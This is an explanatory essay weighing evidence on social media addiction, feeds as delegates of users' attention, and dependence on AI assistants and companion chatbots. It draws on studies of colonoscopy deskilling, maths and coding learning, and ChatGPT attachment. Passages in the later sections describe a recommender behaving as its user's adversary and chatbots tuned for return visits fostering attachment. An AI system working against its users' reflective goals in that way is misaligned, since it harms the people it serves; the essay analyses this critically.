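Social media addiction is not listed in either of the two main manuals doctors use to diagnose mental disorders, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. The American manual classed pathological gambling as a disorder of impulse control until 2013, when DSM-5 moved it into the same category as alcohol and drug addiction, as *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* explains. ICD-11 recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a subject for further research.

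*The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)* (Mader and Marmet, 2026) lists the three main features of an addictive behaviour in ICD-11. The person has trouble controlling the activity, gives it increasing priority over the rest of life, and continues or escalates it despite the harm. The behaviour must also cause marked distress or impair daily life. A teenager who plays games for eight hours a day all summer, but stops without much trouble when school starts, wouldn't meet these criteria.

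A disorder can exist before a manual lists it. *Online Behavioral Addictions* (Potenza, 2025) suggests that severe problems with social media might already fit ICD-11's category for "other specified" addictive behaviours. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* applied the gaming criteria to patients with problematic social media use and to patients with gaming disorder, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups met any given criterion. This is good evidence that a severe form exists, but a sample of patients can't show how common it is.

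Esther Rincón, a psychology researcher at San Pablo CEU University, described very serious cases, including children who were failing at school, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025). But she said patients rarely come in complaining of an Instagram addiction. They usually have another condition, such as anxiety or depression, and the trouble with social media emerges later. It is then hard to tell whether the heavy use is a cause or a symptom of the illness.

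### How questionnaires can overcount addiction

Because there is no official diagnosis, researchers rely on questionnaires. The most popular, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, is based on the components model, the psychologist Mark Griffiths's theory that all addictions share six features. The scale has one question for each feature.

| Component | What it means | What the Bergen scale asks about |
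|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts | Spending a lot of time thinking about social media |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Feeling an urge to use it more and more |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Using it to forget personal problems |
| Relapse | The person returns to old patterns after cutting down | Trying to cut down and failing |
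| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | Becoming restless when unable to use it |
| Conflict | It damages relationships, work or peace of mind | Harm to a job or studies |

Critics object that some of these questions describe enthusiasm. A keen amateur cellist may think about music all day and want to play more and more, but nobody would think she needs treatment. Researchers made this point satirically by adapting such a questionnaire to time spent offline with friends. They classified 69% of participants as addicted.

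In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues tested the objection on 2,761 Spanish students with an average age of about 15. Students who scored higher on the other four components were more depressed, anxious and lonely. But when the researchers held those four constant, students with higher salience and tolerance were less depressed, anxious and lonely, and more satisfied with life. The researchers recommend dropping both components from the scales.

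Salience and tolerance seem to add little evidence of illness once we know whether someone has lost control or come to harm. I would be wary of concluding that thinking about social media all day is good for teenagers, because the reversal appears only after a statistical adjustment and rests on two questions per scale. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) also caution that similar symptoms don't show that the same mental processes sustain drug use and social media use.

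Even a questionnaire with better questions needs a sensible threshold. In national surveys of Switzerland, Mader and Marmet asked five questions derived from ICD-11, about such things as failed attempts to cut down and neglect of other interests. They classified anyone who scored above 20 out of 100 as a problematic user. Someone who answers "rarely" to all five questions scores 25 and is therefore included. By this measure, 27.7% of people who used social media at least weekly were problematic users in 2025, up from 20.0% in 2023.

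They chose that threshold because it best separated people with many symptoms of depression and anxiety from everyone else. The separation was only moderate, scoring 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among 15-year-olds, their method gave a rate of 35.5%, while another Swiss survey, using the Social Media Disorder Scale, gave 6.9%. A fivefold difference between two surveys a year apart must come mostly from differences in measurement.

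### Do people who call themselves addicted have symptoms?

Anderson and Wood had argued that most people aren't addicted to their devices. They later asked 380 US Instagram users how addicted they felt and checked them for symptoms such as cravings and withdrawal. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially. Only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

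News coverage may encourage people to call their use an addiction rather than a habit. Anderson and Wood found that, over three years, 4,383 US news articles mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 mentioned "social media habit". In an experiment with another 824 users, they had some reflect on their use as an addiction before answering questions, while others went straight to the questions. The first group felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

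This suggests that the addiction label can do harm, since people who feel unable to change may not try. But people can feel less in control without actually being so. The effect might also have come from reflecting on overuse of any kind, so a fairer comparison would have asked the second group to reflect on their use as a habit.

The 2% figure is also uncertain, since it amounts to about eight people and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 1% to 4%. The participants were 44 years old on average, so we can't infer much about teenagers from them. The addiction label is also sometimes accurate. In *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction*, a small interview study of young people in Spain, only participants the researchers had rated at medium or high risk called themselves addicted to their phones.

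### Measuring self-control without a diagnosis

Economists can avoid the argument over symptoms by observing what people choose. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as self-control problems combined with habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

In 2020 researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To detect habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

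Participants predicted this after-effect quite accurately. They also knew about the payments three weeks in advance and could have made the later cut easier by starting early, yet they hardly reduced their use before they could earn the money.

The researchers tested for self-control problems by letting a random group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override one on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, and someone with perfect self-control would have had no reason to. But 78% set limits that restricted their use and were still using them in the final weeks. On average, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

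Habit formation makes the long-run effect larger. After the 56-minute cut, use stayed 19 minutes lower, then 12 minutes lower, which is 63% of 19. As a rough estimate, if the effect kept shrinking at that rate, the later reductions would total 19/(1 − 0.63), or about 51 minutes. Each minute cut would therefore reduce later use by about 0.9 minutes, and a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 42. In the economists' full model, the long-run reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

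That 31% is a share of the time people spent on the apps, not the share of people who are addicted. The estimate assumes that the limits removed self-control problems entirely. If they removed only some, the true figure would be higher. The model also assumes that habits fade at a constant rate, and it leaves out the effect of one person's use on other people's. The figure could also be too high, because the researchers guided participants through setting limits, and some may have cut back partly because it was suggested. The first months of the pandemic were an unusual time to measure screen use, and people use web browsers for much more than feeds.

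In *Digital addiction* (2026), a later paper for policymakers, the same three economists conclude that many people are addicted to social media. That follows from their definition, but the definition sets no minimum severity, so someone who often eats two biscuits after planning to eat one, and comes to expect the second, would also be slightly addicted. The economists estimate that self-control problems with social media cost the average user the equivalent of $4.62 over three weeks, which is a real loss but far smaller than the losses that ruin some gamblers.

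### Using a platform one would rather abolish

People can also regret using a platform without having any problem with self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students what it would take to get them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew their answers could determine whether they received a real offer, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

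| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if the other participating students had also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

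A student who quits alone misses jokes and party invitations, but there is less to miss if everyone quits. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same researchers report that fear of missing out was the most common reason people stayed on a platform they wished they could switch off for everyone. Of these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave it as their main reason. The researchers found no such trap for map apps, which only 5% of people would prefer to live without.

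The results are weaker evidence about users in general. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation, and those asked about Instagram thought there was a 45% chance that the collective shutdown would happen. Some may also have wanted only a break, since 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week shutdown but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

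Not everyone who wishes they could leave Instagram is addicted to it. A student may open it each evening for no longer than she planned and still wish that nobody used it. A time limit wouldn't help her, because her problem is that her friends use it.

### Does compulsive use harm teenagers?

The strongest claims of harm concern adolescents. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that social media is unsafe for them and harms millions each year in the US alone. It treats whether social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s as a separate question, which present-day experiments alone can't settle.

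Yunyu Xiao of Weill Cornell Medicine and her colleagues followed American children over several years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), total hours online did not predict suicide risk, but compulsive use did. Signs of compulsive use included distress when separated from a device and difficulty cutting back. Suicidal thoughts and behaviour were two to three times as likely in children whose addictive use increased as in those whose addictive use stayed low.

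This supports judging use by loss of control rather than by time, but it doesn't establish that the compulsive use caused the suicidal thoughts. An unhappy child may cling to a phone for comfort and be more upset without it. *Associations in Both Directions Between Internet Gaming Disorder and Suicidal Ideation* found that, among Chinese adolescents who played games, gaming disorder predicted suicidal thoughts a year later, and suicidal thoughts predicted later gaming disorder. The psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent critic of the causal claim, argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently.

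In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, adults aged 18 to 24 could choose to take a week off social media. Among those who did, symptoms of depression fell by 25% and anxiety by 16%, as Newser's *Brief Social Media 'Detox' Can Improve Mental Health* reports. Because participants were not assigned at random, the study cannot establish that the break caused the improvement. People who volunteer for a break may expect to feel better, and some would have improved anyway.

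Randomised experiments find much smaller effects. Allcott and his co-authors cite one in which adults who left Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of wellbeing, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In their own experiment, the payments had an effect of the same size, mostly through better concentration, and did not significantly change depression or anxiety.

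Those who blame social media reply that such experiments take one person off a platform while their friends stay, so the person gains free time but loses company. If so, the trap that Bursztyn and his colleagues describe would keep these experiments from detecting the benefit of everyone leaving together. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* describes a test of this in Bradford, England, which will randomise groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 and measure their anxiety. It received ethical approval in May 2026. Until trials like this report results, large average harm to teenagers remains possible but unproven, though the evidence of harm to a vulnerable minority is stronger.

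### How many users are addicted?

Anderson and Wood's results suggest that at most a few per cent of adult Instagram users have a behavioural addiction. The share is probably below the 2% they reported, because they counted people at risk rather than people with a diagnosis. The rate may be higher among teenagers. The 6.9% reported for Swiss 15-year-olds is a plausible upper estimate, since the scale used includes the disputed questions about salience and tolerance.

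"Addiction-like" could reasonably describe the larger group of people who repeatedly fail to cut down and lose a lot of time as a result but can still manage their lives. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes of use a day for 13% of their participants, who seem the best candidates for the term. The same problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22%, and the term would be misleading for them. Most people fall somewhere in between, with a self-control problem that makes them lose time they would rather have spent otherwise.

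A single symptom doesn't reliably show which group someone belongs to. In the same experiment, 41% of participants often or always had at least one symptom that the researchers classed as severe, such as losing sleep over their phone, but only 19% thought their phone made their life worse. Even so, if only 2% of a platform's billion users were addicted, that would be 20 million people.

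## Does handing one's attention to a feed meet the conditions for legitimate delegation?

Most people who scroll through a feed are not addicted to it, so resolving the dispute over addiction wouldn't settle whether the handover is legitimate. Someone with perfect self-control can still delegate badly, for example to an agent that works for somebody else. The table compares an airliner's autopilot with a feed that ranks posts by engagement.

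| Condition | Autopilot holding a heading | Feed ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The pilot engages it | The user opens the app; general terms cover the rest |
| Bounded scope | It holds one heading until the pilot changes it | No limit on time or topic unless the user sets one |
| Shared goal | The pilot selects the heading | The company decides which responses count |
| Shown competence | Certification and a service record | Tests of what raises engagement |
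| Intelligible oversight | Instruments show the selected and actual headings | The user sees the posts, but not why they appeared |
| Contest and withdrawal | A disconnect control within reach | Skipping and closing are easy; staying away may not be |
| Preserved human capacity | Airlines can schedule practice | Nobody checks |
| Someone answerable | Maker, airline, crew and regulator | The company, mostly for severe harm |

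The feed has a stronger claim to authorisation than its critics usually allow. A person who has opened the same video app every day for two years knows that it will choose the clips. On Porter's account, this knowing handover is tacit authorisation, although Mateescu holds that passive use can't authorise anything. It is less plausible that this person also agreed to let the software learn which clips keep them up on a weeknight.

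### Who sets the goal, and who notices a failure?

An engagement-ranked feed chooses what its user sees, and its operator earns more the longer the user stays. The user may enjoy that time, but the operator has no financial reason to help them leave.

The user is often not the paying customer either. *The attention market* argues that companies sell the ability to influence what people attend to by changing what they see and hear. It loosely compares this to the labour market, where employers buy influence over how people use their capacity for work. But employees usually know who employs them and what they earn, while someone watching free videos rarely knows who is bidding for their attention.

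A pilot can see from the heading indicator within seconds that an autopilot has turned the wrong way, but nothing on a feed's screen distinguishes an hour the user would rather have spent differently from a good one. The user also never sees the posts that the system passed over. Allcott and his co-authors detected overuse by giving people time limits, but no one can tell from an average across 2,000 participants which of their own evenings went badly.

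Unlike an autopilot, whose task ends with the flight, a feed has no end point. This becomes a problem when the user came for something that does end, such as catching up with friends, and the ranking gives no weight to whether they have finished. Endlessness alone is no objection to a feed, since a radio station also broadcasts without end.

### When use makes it harder to stop

A feed may weaken people's ability to direct their own attention, which they also need to notice when it is time to leave. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, treat allocating attention well as a moral skill and argue that recommendation algorithms can undermine it. Someone with this skill might notice that a friend has gone quiet. Autopilots can also weaken the skills pilots need to take over, as the Air France crash suggests, but a pilot with weaker skills still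 wants to land, and the airline can require time in a simulator. There is no simulator check for the skill of allocating attention, so it is hard to tell how much of it people lose.

Companies can also make leaving tedious. Around 2020, people who wanted to deactivate a Facebook account had to find the option in a series of menus, get past photos of friends with captions saying that each would miss them, and choose a reason for leaving. Permanent deletion took 30 days, and logging in during that time cancelled it, so someone who opened the app out of habit could undo the decision by accident.

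The law can hold companies responsible for feeds, as it does for aircraft and cars. Lawson's *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* mentions a California jury that held Meta and Google liable for fuelling a young woman's childhood addiction to their platforms. But a lawsuit like that needs a serious injury. Nobody has to report that a feed takes twenty minutes a day from its users, though airlines must report serious incidents even when no one is hurt.

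### An opponent that doesn't look like one

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that a recommender system can be its user's adversary. Crook defines a system as adversarial if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on the user acting against their higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are aims that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as health or a career. A system can meet this definition even if nobody intends the conflict and the software has no representation of what the user wants.

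Crook adds that people fail to defend themselves against recommenders because they don't recognise them as agents. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path. People recognise agents like the dog partly by their bodies and their unprompted movement. A recommender has no body and acts only when somebody opens the app, so it doesn't trigger the same caution. Yet it pursues a goal, learns and adapts, abilities that make an opponent hard to handle.

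Crook sets four conditions for blaming harm on this combination:

- The user comes to harm by acting against their higher-order goals.
- The system behaves as if its success depended on their doing so.
- The harm would have been less without the system's agent-like abilities.
- The harm would have been less if the user had recognised the system as an agent.

The claim about success needs qualifying, because watch time includes minutes users welcome as well as minutes they regret. If self-control problems account for about a third of feed use, as the estimate by Allcott and his co-authors suggests, most of a feed's measured success doesn't depend on users acting against their own plans. But a third is still too much for legitimate delegation, just as it would be if an autopilot worked against the pilot for that share of a flight.

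Crook admits that the claim about recognition has the least support. It rests on experiments in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it. The time-limit experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim. Most participants chose to restrict their own use, so they evidently knew to guard against the apps, but they still overused them without limits. A notice reading "you are dealing with an agent" might therefore change little.

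An autopilot doesn't look like an agent either, but this is usually harmless because its success is measured by the gap between the selected and actual headings, and a pilot's mistakes don't narrow that gap.

### Do companies wrong the people who use their feeds?

One argument in business ethics is that a social media company wrongs people by addicting them, whether or not it meant to. Addiction harms their sleep, work and friendships. The benefits don't excuse this, because a platform could connect friends without infinite scroll or unpredictable rewards. The company also insults its users by using data from each person's own activity to make the feed harder for that person to leave, whereas cigarettes aren't tailored to each smoker. Finally, the company exploits people who can't easily stay away, since hardly anyone can avoid the internet the way a recovering gambler can avoid casinos.

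According to the same argument, the business model is to blame, because a platform funded by advertising earns more the longer people look at it. A tobacco company, by contrast, earns as much from a customer who throws the cigarettes away as from one who smokes them.

This argument covers only addicted users, who are probably a few per cent of adults. The point about data applies to everyone, but the company also uses that data to avoid showing football to people who dislike it. Using a person's data is demeaning only if the company turns it against them, so whether a feed demeans its users depends largely on what its ranking is for.

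Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, judge the whole market instead of individual companies. They use a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who asks whether a market causes extreme harm to individuals, harms society, depends on people who can't choose well, or exploits those with urgent needs. A market can be "noxious" if it does badly enough on any one of these, and Castro and Pham think the attention economy does badly on all of them.

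Their evidence is uneven. The case for individual harm relies on correlations and on the rise in teenage depression from about 2011, whose cause researchers still dispute. Some of the evidence about people's choices shows only what designers intended. Nir Eyal's manual *Hooked*, for instance, teaches developers to trigger a user, prompt an action, give a variable reward and get the user to invest something in the product, but it doesn't show how well the method works. The claim about need is more convincing. By 2015, 97% of American 12th-graders used social media, and a teenager who stayed off it risked missing invitations. The students Bursztyn and his colleagues surveyed gave similar reasons for staying.

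In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) argues that feeds fail to respect autonomy. The paper takes two requirements from medical ethics: freedom from controlling influences and the capacity to act intentionally. Varshney thinks recommenders deprive people of that freedom, and that they often deprive people of the capacity to act intentionally because users must accept the service as it is or go without.

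It seems too strong to say that a feed controls people, since they can swipe it away. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, likewise resists the view that the harm consists in controlling users. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, also doubts that "manipulation" is the right word, because manipulation normally requires a manipulative intention or attitude, and much algorithmic curation has none behind it. Graff instead explains the wrong by appeal to people's right to their own reasons.

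Judging a feed as a delegate avoids much of this dispute. A travel agent who books the wrong hotel because the hotel pays a commission has failed the client, even if the agent hasn't controlled or manipulated anyone. A feed can fail its user in the same way if it ranks posts by a criterion the user doesn't, on reflection, want.

### People choose their feeds, and everything steers

Billions of people open these apps voluntarily and get a great deal from them at no charge. The economist William Rinehart estimated in 2021 that a year of Facebook was worth more than $4,500 to an average user, with similar figures for TikTok. The students in Bursztyn's experiment placed a lower but still substantial value on TikTok, at a rate of about $715 a year.

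However, most of those students would also have paid for everyone to quit together, so the price they put on leaving alone partly reflects the disadvantage of being the only one who has left. A visit can also be worth making and still be much worse than it would have been with a better ranking. People's choices are therefore good evidence that they authorised the feed, but weaker evidence that it serves their goals.

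Steering matters for delegation when users can't see or change it and it works towards someone else's goal. Steering isn't objectionable in itself because, as defenders of feeds can argue, no presentation is neutral. Newspaper editors choose a front page, supermarkets put sweets by the till, and a newest-first feed favours whoever posts most often. But an editor prints one front page for everybody and can't find out that a particular reader is weakest at eleven at night. Castro and Pham point out that talk radio also courts loyal, angry audiences for advertisers, yet a listener can switch it off, and a radio doesn't send alerts to bring the listener back.

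### The cost of protecting people from their choices

If the state limited how long adults could scroll, it would be claiming to know better than they do how to spend their time. It would often be wrong, because a limit strict enough to help the heaviest users would also take away time that others value. Castro and Pham cite research in which older adults who used social media often reported less loneliness. That is only a correlation, but it would be careless to impose a general limit without knowing whether it is causal.

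Defenders of the business-ethics argument answer that a company that ignores people's interests insults them more than a paternalist does. The paternalist at least cares what is good for them, while the company treats them as if they didn't matter. This is a fair criticism of the company, but it doesn't show that a regulator would choose well for users.

Castro and Pham prefer measures that treat users as agents, such as warning labels like those on cigarettes. Tobacco is a weak precedent for labels alone, because the research they quote also credits taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free rules. But many other measures don't override users' choices either. A time limit that users set for themselves enforces their own decision, and a rule that accounts must be easy to delete restricts only the company. The objection to overriding users' choices is also much weaker for children, whom the law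 already protects from many of their own choices.

Some harms fall on people who never opened the app, and limiting those harms isn't paternalism. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon describe attention as a common good threatened by over-exploitation, and they include political harm among the results.

Mariani (2026), in *Regulating the Attention Economy*, argues that regulators should judge markets for attention by user autonomy and not make competition their guiding aim. Competition might let dissatisfied users move to a better feed, but companies that compete for people's time could well do so by making their feeds harder to put down.

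### Cars and cockpits fail some of the same tests

Partial driving automation does badly on several of these conditions. Ford's manual left out an important limit of the Mach-E's cruise control, and drivers tend to stop watching a system that usually works. Boeing's MCAS software did worse on authorisation than most feeds do, because pilots at first didn't know it existed.

So feeds and driving systems differ in degree on competence, oversight, preserved capacity and answerability, and a badly run driving system can do worse than a well-run feed. A bad clip wastes only a few seconds, so it is reasonable to require less proof for a feed than for a car, at least for a single choice.

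The two cases differ much more in whether the company shares the user's goal. The driver in San Antonio wanted to avoid the stopped Honda, and Ford had nothing to gain from a crash. When investigators find a fault like that, the maker and the customer both want it fixed, even if they disagree about who should pay. With a feed, a change that helps people leave when they have had enough can lower the engagement figure the company is trying to raise.

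### Feeds that could pass

This conflict comes from ranking by engagement, and a recommender can rank by something else. A man cooking dinner asks a music service for an hour of quiet jazz. He has authorised the service to choose songs within a set style and time, and he can see the queue, reorder it and hear at once whether the music is any good. He may forget how to find new records, but that would do him little harm. If he pays a subscription, the company earns the same whether he listens for one hour or five. But it still wants him to renew and may promote certain artists for its own reasons, so its goals may differ from his.

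A social feed could work similarly if it ranked posts by an aim the user had stated, such as news from her town and anything important from twenty friends, and told her when she had seen it all. She could check the result against her request, which she can't do with a feed that infers what she wants from her clicks. She might ask for a narrow feed, like the Twitter users who preferred fewer posts from their political opponents, or even for an hour of furious arguments. A feed that followed either request would be a faithful delegate, though not necessarily good for her or for public debate.

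Varshney suggests testing such designs with questionnaires that psychologists already use to measure autonomy. These cover whether people act in line with their own values, take an interest in their own experiences and resist outside control. Averaged over many users, the scores could show how well a recommender respects autonomy. Researchers would have to assign feeds at random to separate a feed's effect from differences between the people who choose different feeds. If a company trained its software directly on the scores, the software might learn to raise them without giving people more control.

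## Do AI assistants and companion chatbots create the same kinds of dependence?

An AI assistant does tasks for its user, as an autopilot does, so it could weaken a skill that the user still needs. It could also be hard to stop using, because its developer may train it on whether people approve of its replies, or judge it by how often they come back, much as a company tunes a feed. With companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, the main worry is that they could be hard to stop using. Agents that send emails or buy things may also do something their user would have stopped.

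The evidence about skill is the most direct, because researchers can take the AI away and test what people can do without it.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. In one pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

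*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI software before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once introduced, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without the software in the three months after it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

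Taken at face value, these figures imply that a hospital benefits overall only if it uses the software in more than about 43% of examinations. Below that share, the 6 points doctors lose in examinations without the software add up to more than the 8.1 points they gain in examinations with it.

The figures don't establish that AI caused the doctors to lose skill, because nobody assigned them at random to start using it and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits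 instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

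| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For both groups, the difference between the first and last columns could easily be due to chance. The two results may not conflict, though. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not have detected the same decline if the Polish doctors were mostly missing small growths. That would fit with their finding as many advanced adenomas as before. The trial could also have missed a modest decline, since some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

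AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors trained with the software later did better colonoscopies than those trained without it, though the study compared only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in just one study, the Polish one. This evidence justifies checking doctors' unaided performance from time to time, but it is too limited to show that AI makes them worse.

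### A maths exam without the chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) used random assignment. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes, a second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

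GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, raised pupils' practice grades by 48%, but these pupils scored 17% lower on the exam than pupils who never had AI. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127% and did little or no harm to exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch".

The good result for the tutor is less encouraging than it looks, because pupils who used it did far better in practice but not clearly better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both groups were learning far more than they were. The two chatbots are also hard to compare, because the tutor's instructions included the correct solutions, whereas GPT-4 on its own often got the problems wrong. Some pupils may therefore have done badly because they had studied mistakes, and today's models would make far fewer mistakes. Since each exam came straight after practice,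 nobody knows how long the harm lasted.

### Asking for code or asking for explanations

Adults at work may be more careful than teenagers in a maths lesson. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

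Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

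| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
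| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the programmers without AI. The lowest-scoring group asked for plenty of help, but only to get past errors. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it, and they probably learned to spot errors by working through their own.

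These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone curious enough to ask why the code works might have scored well anyway. The programmers also had only an hour to learn Trio and no need to use it again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole job to harm learning more than a chat window does, since the user does even less.

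Later findings are similar but not conclusive. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online records with entry to supervised contests that ban AI. The results were consistent with the contests admitting programmers who used AI to supplement practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice, even though both groups could produce identical work online.

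This makes the problem hard for outsiders to see. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but don't show what they learned. Nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding skills across a whole profession.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

Someone can become attached to a chatbot without losing any skill. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of attachment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics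 or a free choice).

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This widely reported result is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned each person a type of chatbot but not an amount of use. Someone going through a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier.

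In the randomised comparisons, people given the expressive voice spent more time with the chatbot than people who typed (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4), but at average levels of use they were less dependent on it. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. So a warmer chatbot or a more intimate conversation doesn't necessarily create more dependence.

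Across the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the season. Most participants began with very little dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 72% had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about the people who are most attached.

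### Turning the friendliness up and down

The expressive voice differed from text in many ways at once, so it is hard to know which difference had which effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, describes a way to vary relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites the user to treat the model as a friend, while leaving the model's other abilities about the same. The researchers found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that goes with this behaviour. Adding the pattern while the model writes increases the behaviour, and subtracting it reduces the behaviour, so the researchers could set the dose as they would in a drug trial.

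Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots with different levels of friendliness, and participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants most enjoyed the moderately friendly chatbots and grew most attached to them. The conversations brought no clear benefit to people's mental or social health, even though some people went on wanting to talk to the chatbot. People can similarly want to keep up a habit or check a feed without benefiting from it. A company that adjusted its chatbot to maximise return visits could plausibly arrive at a moderate level of friendliness without anyone intending to foster attachment.

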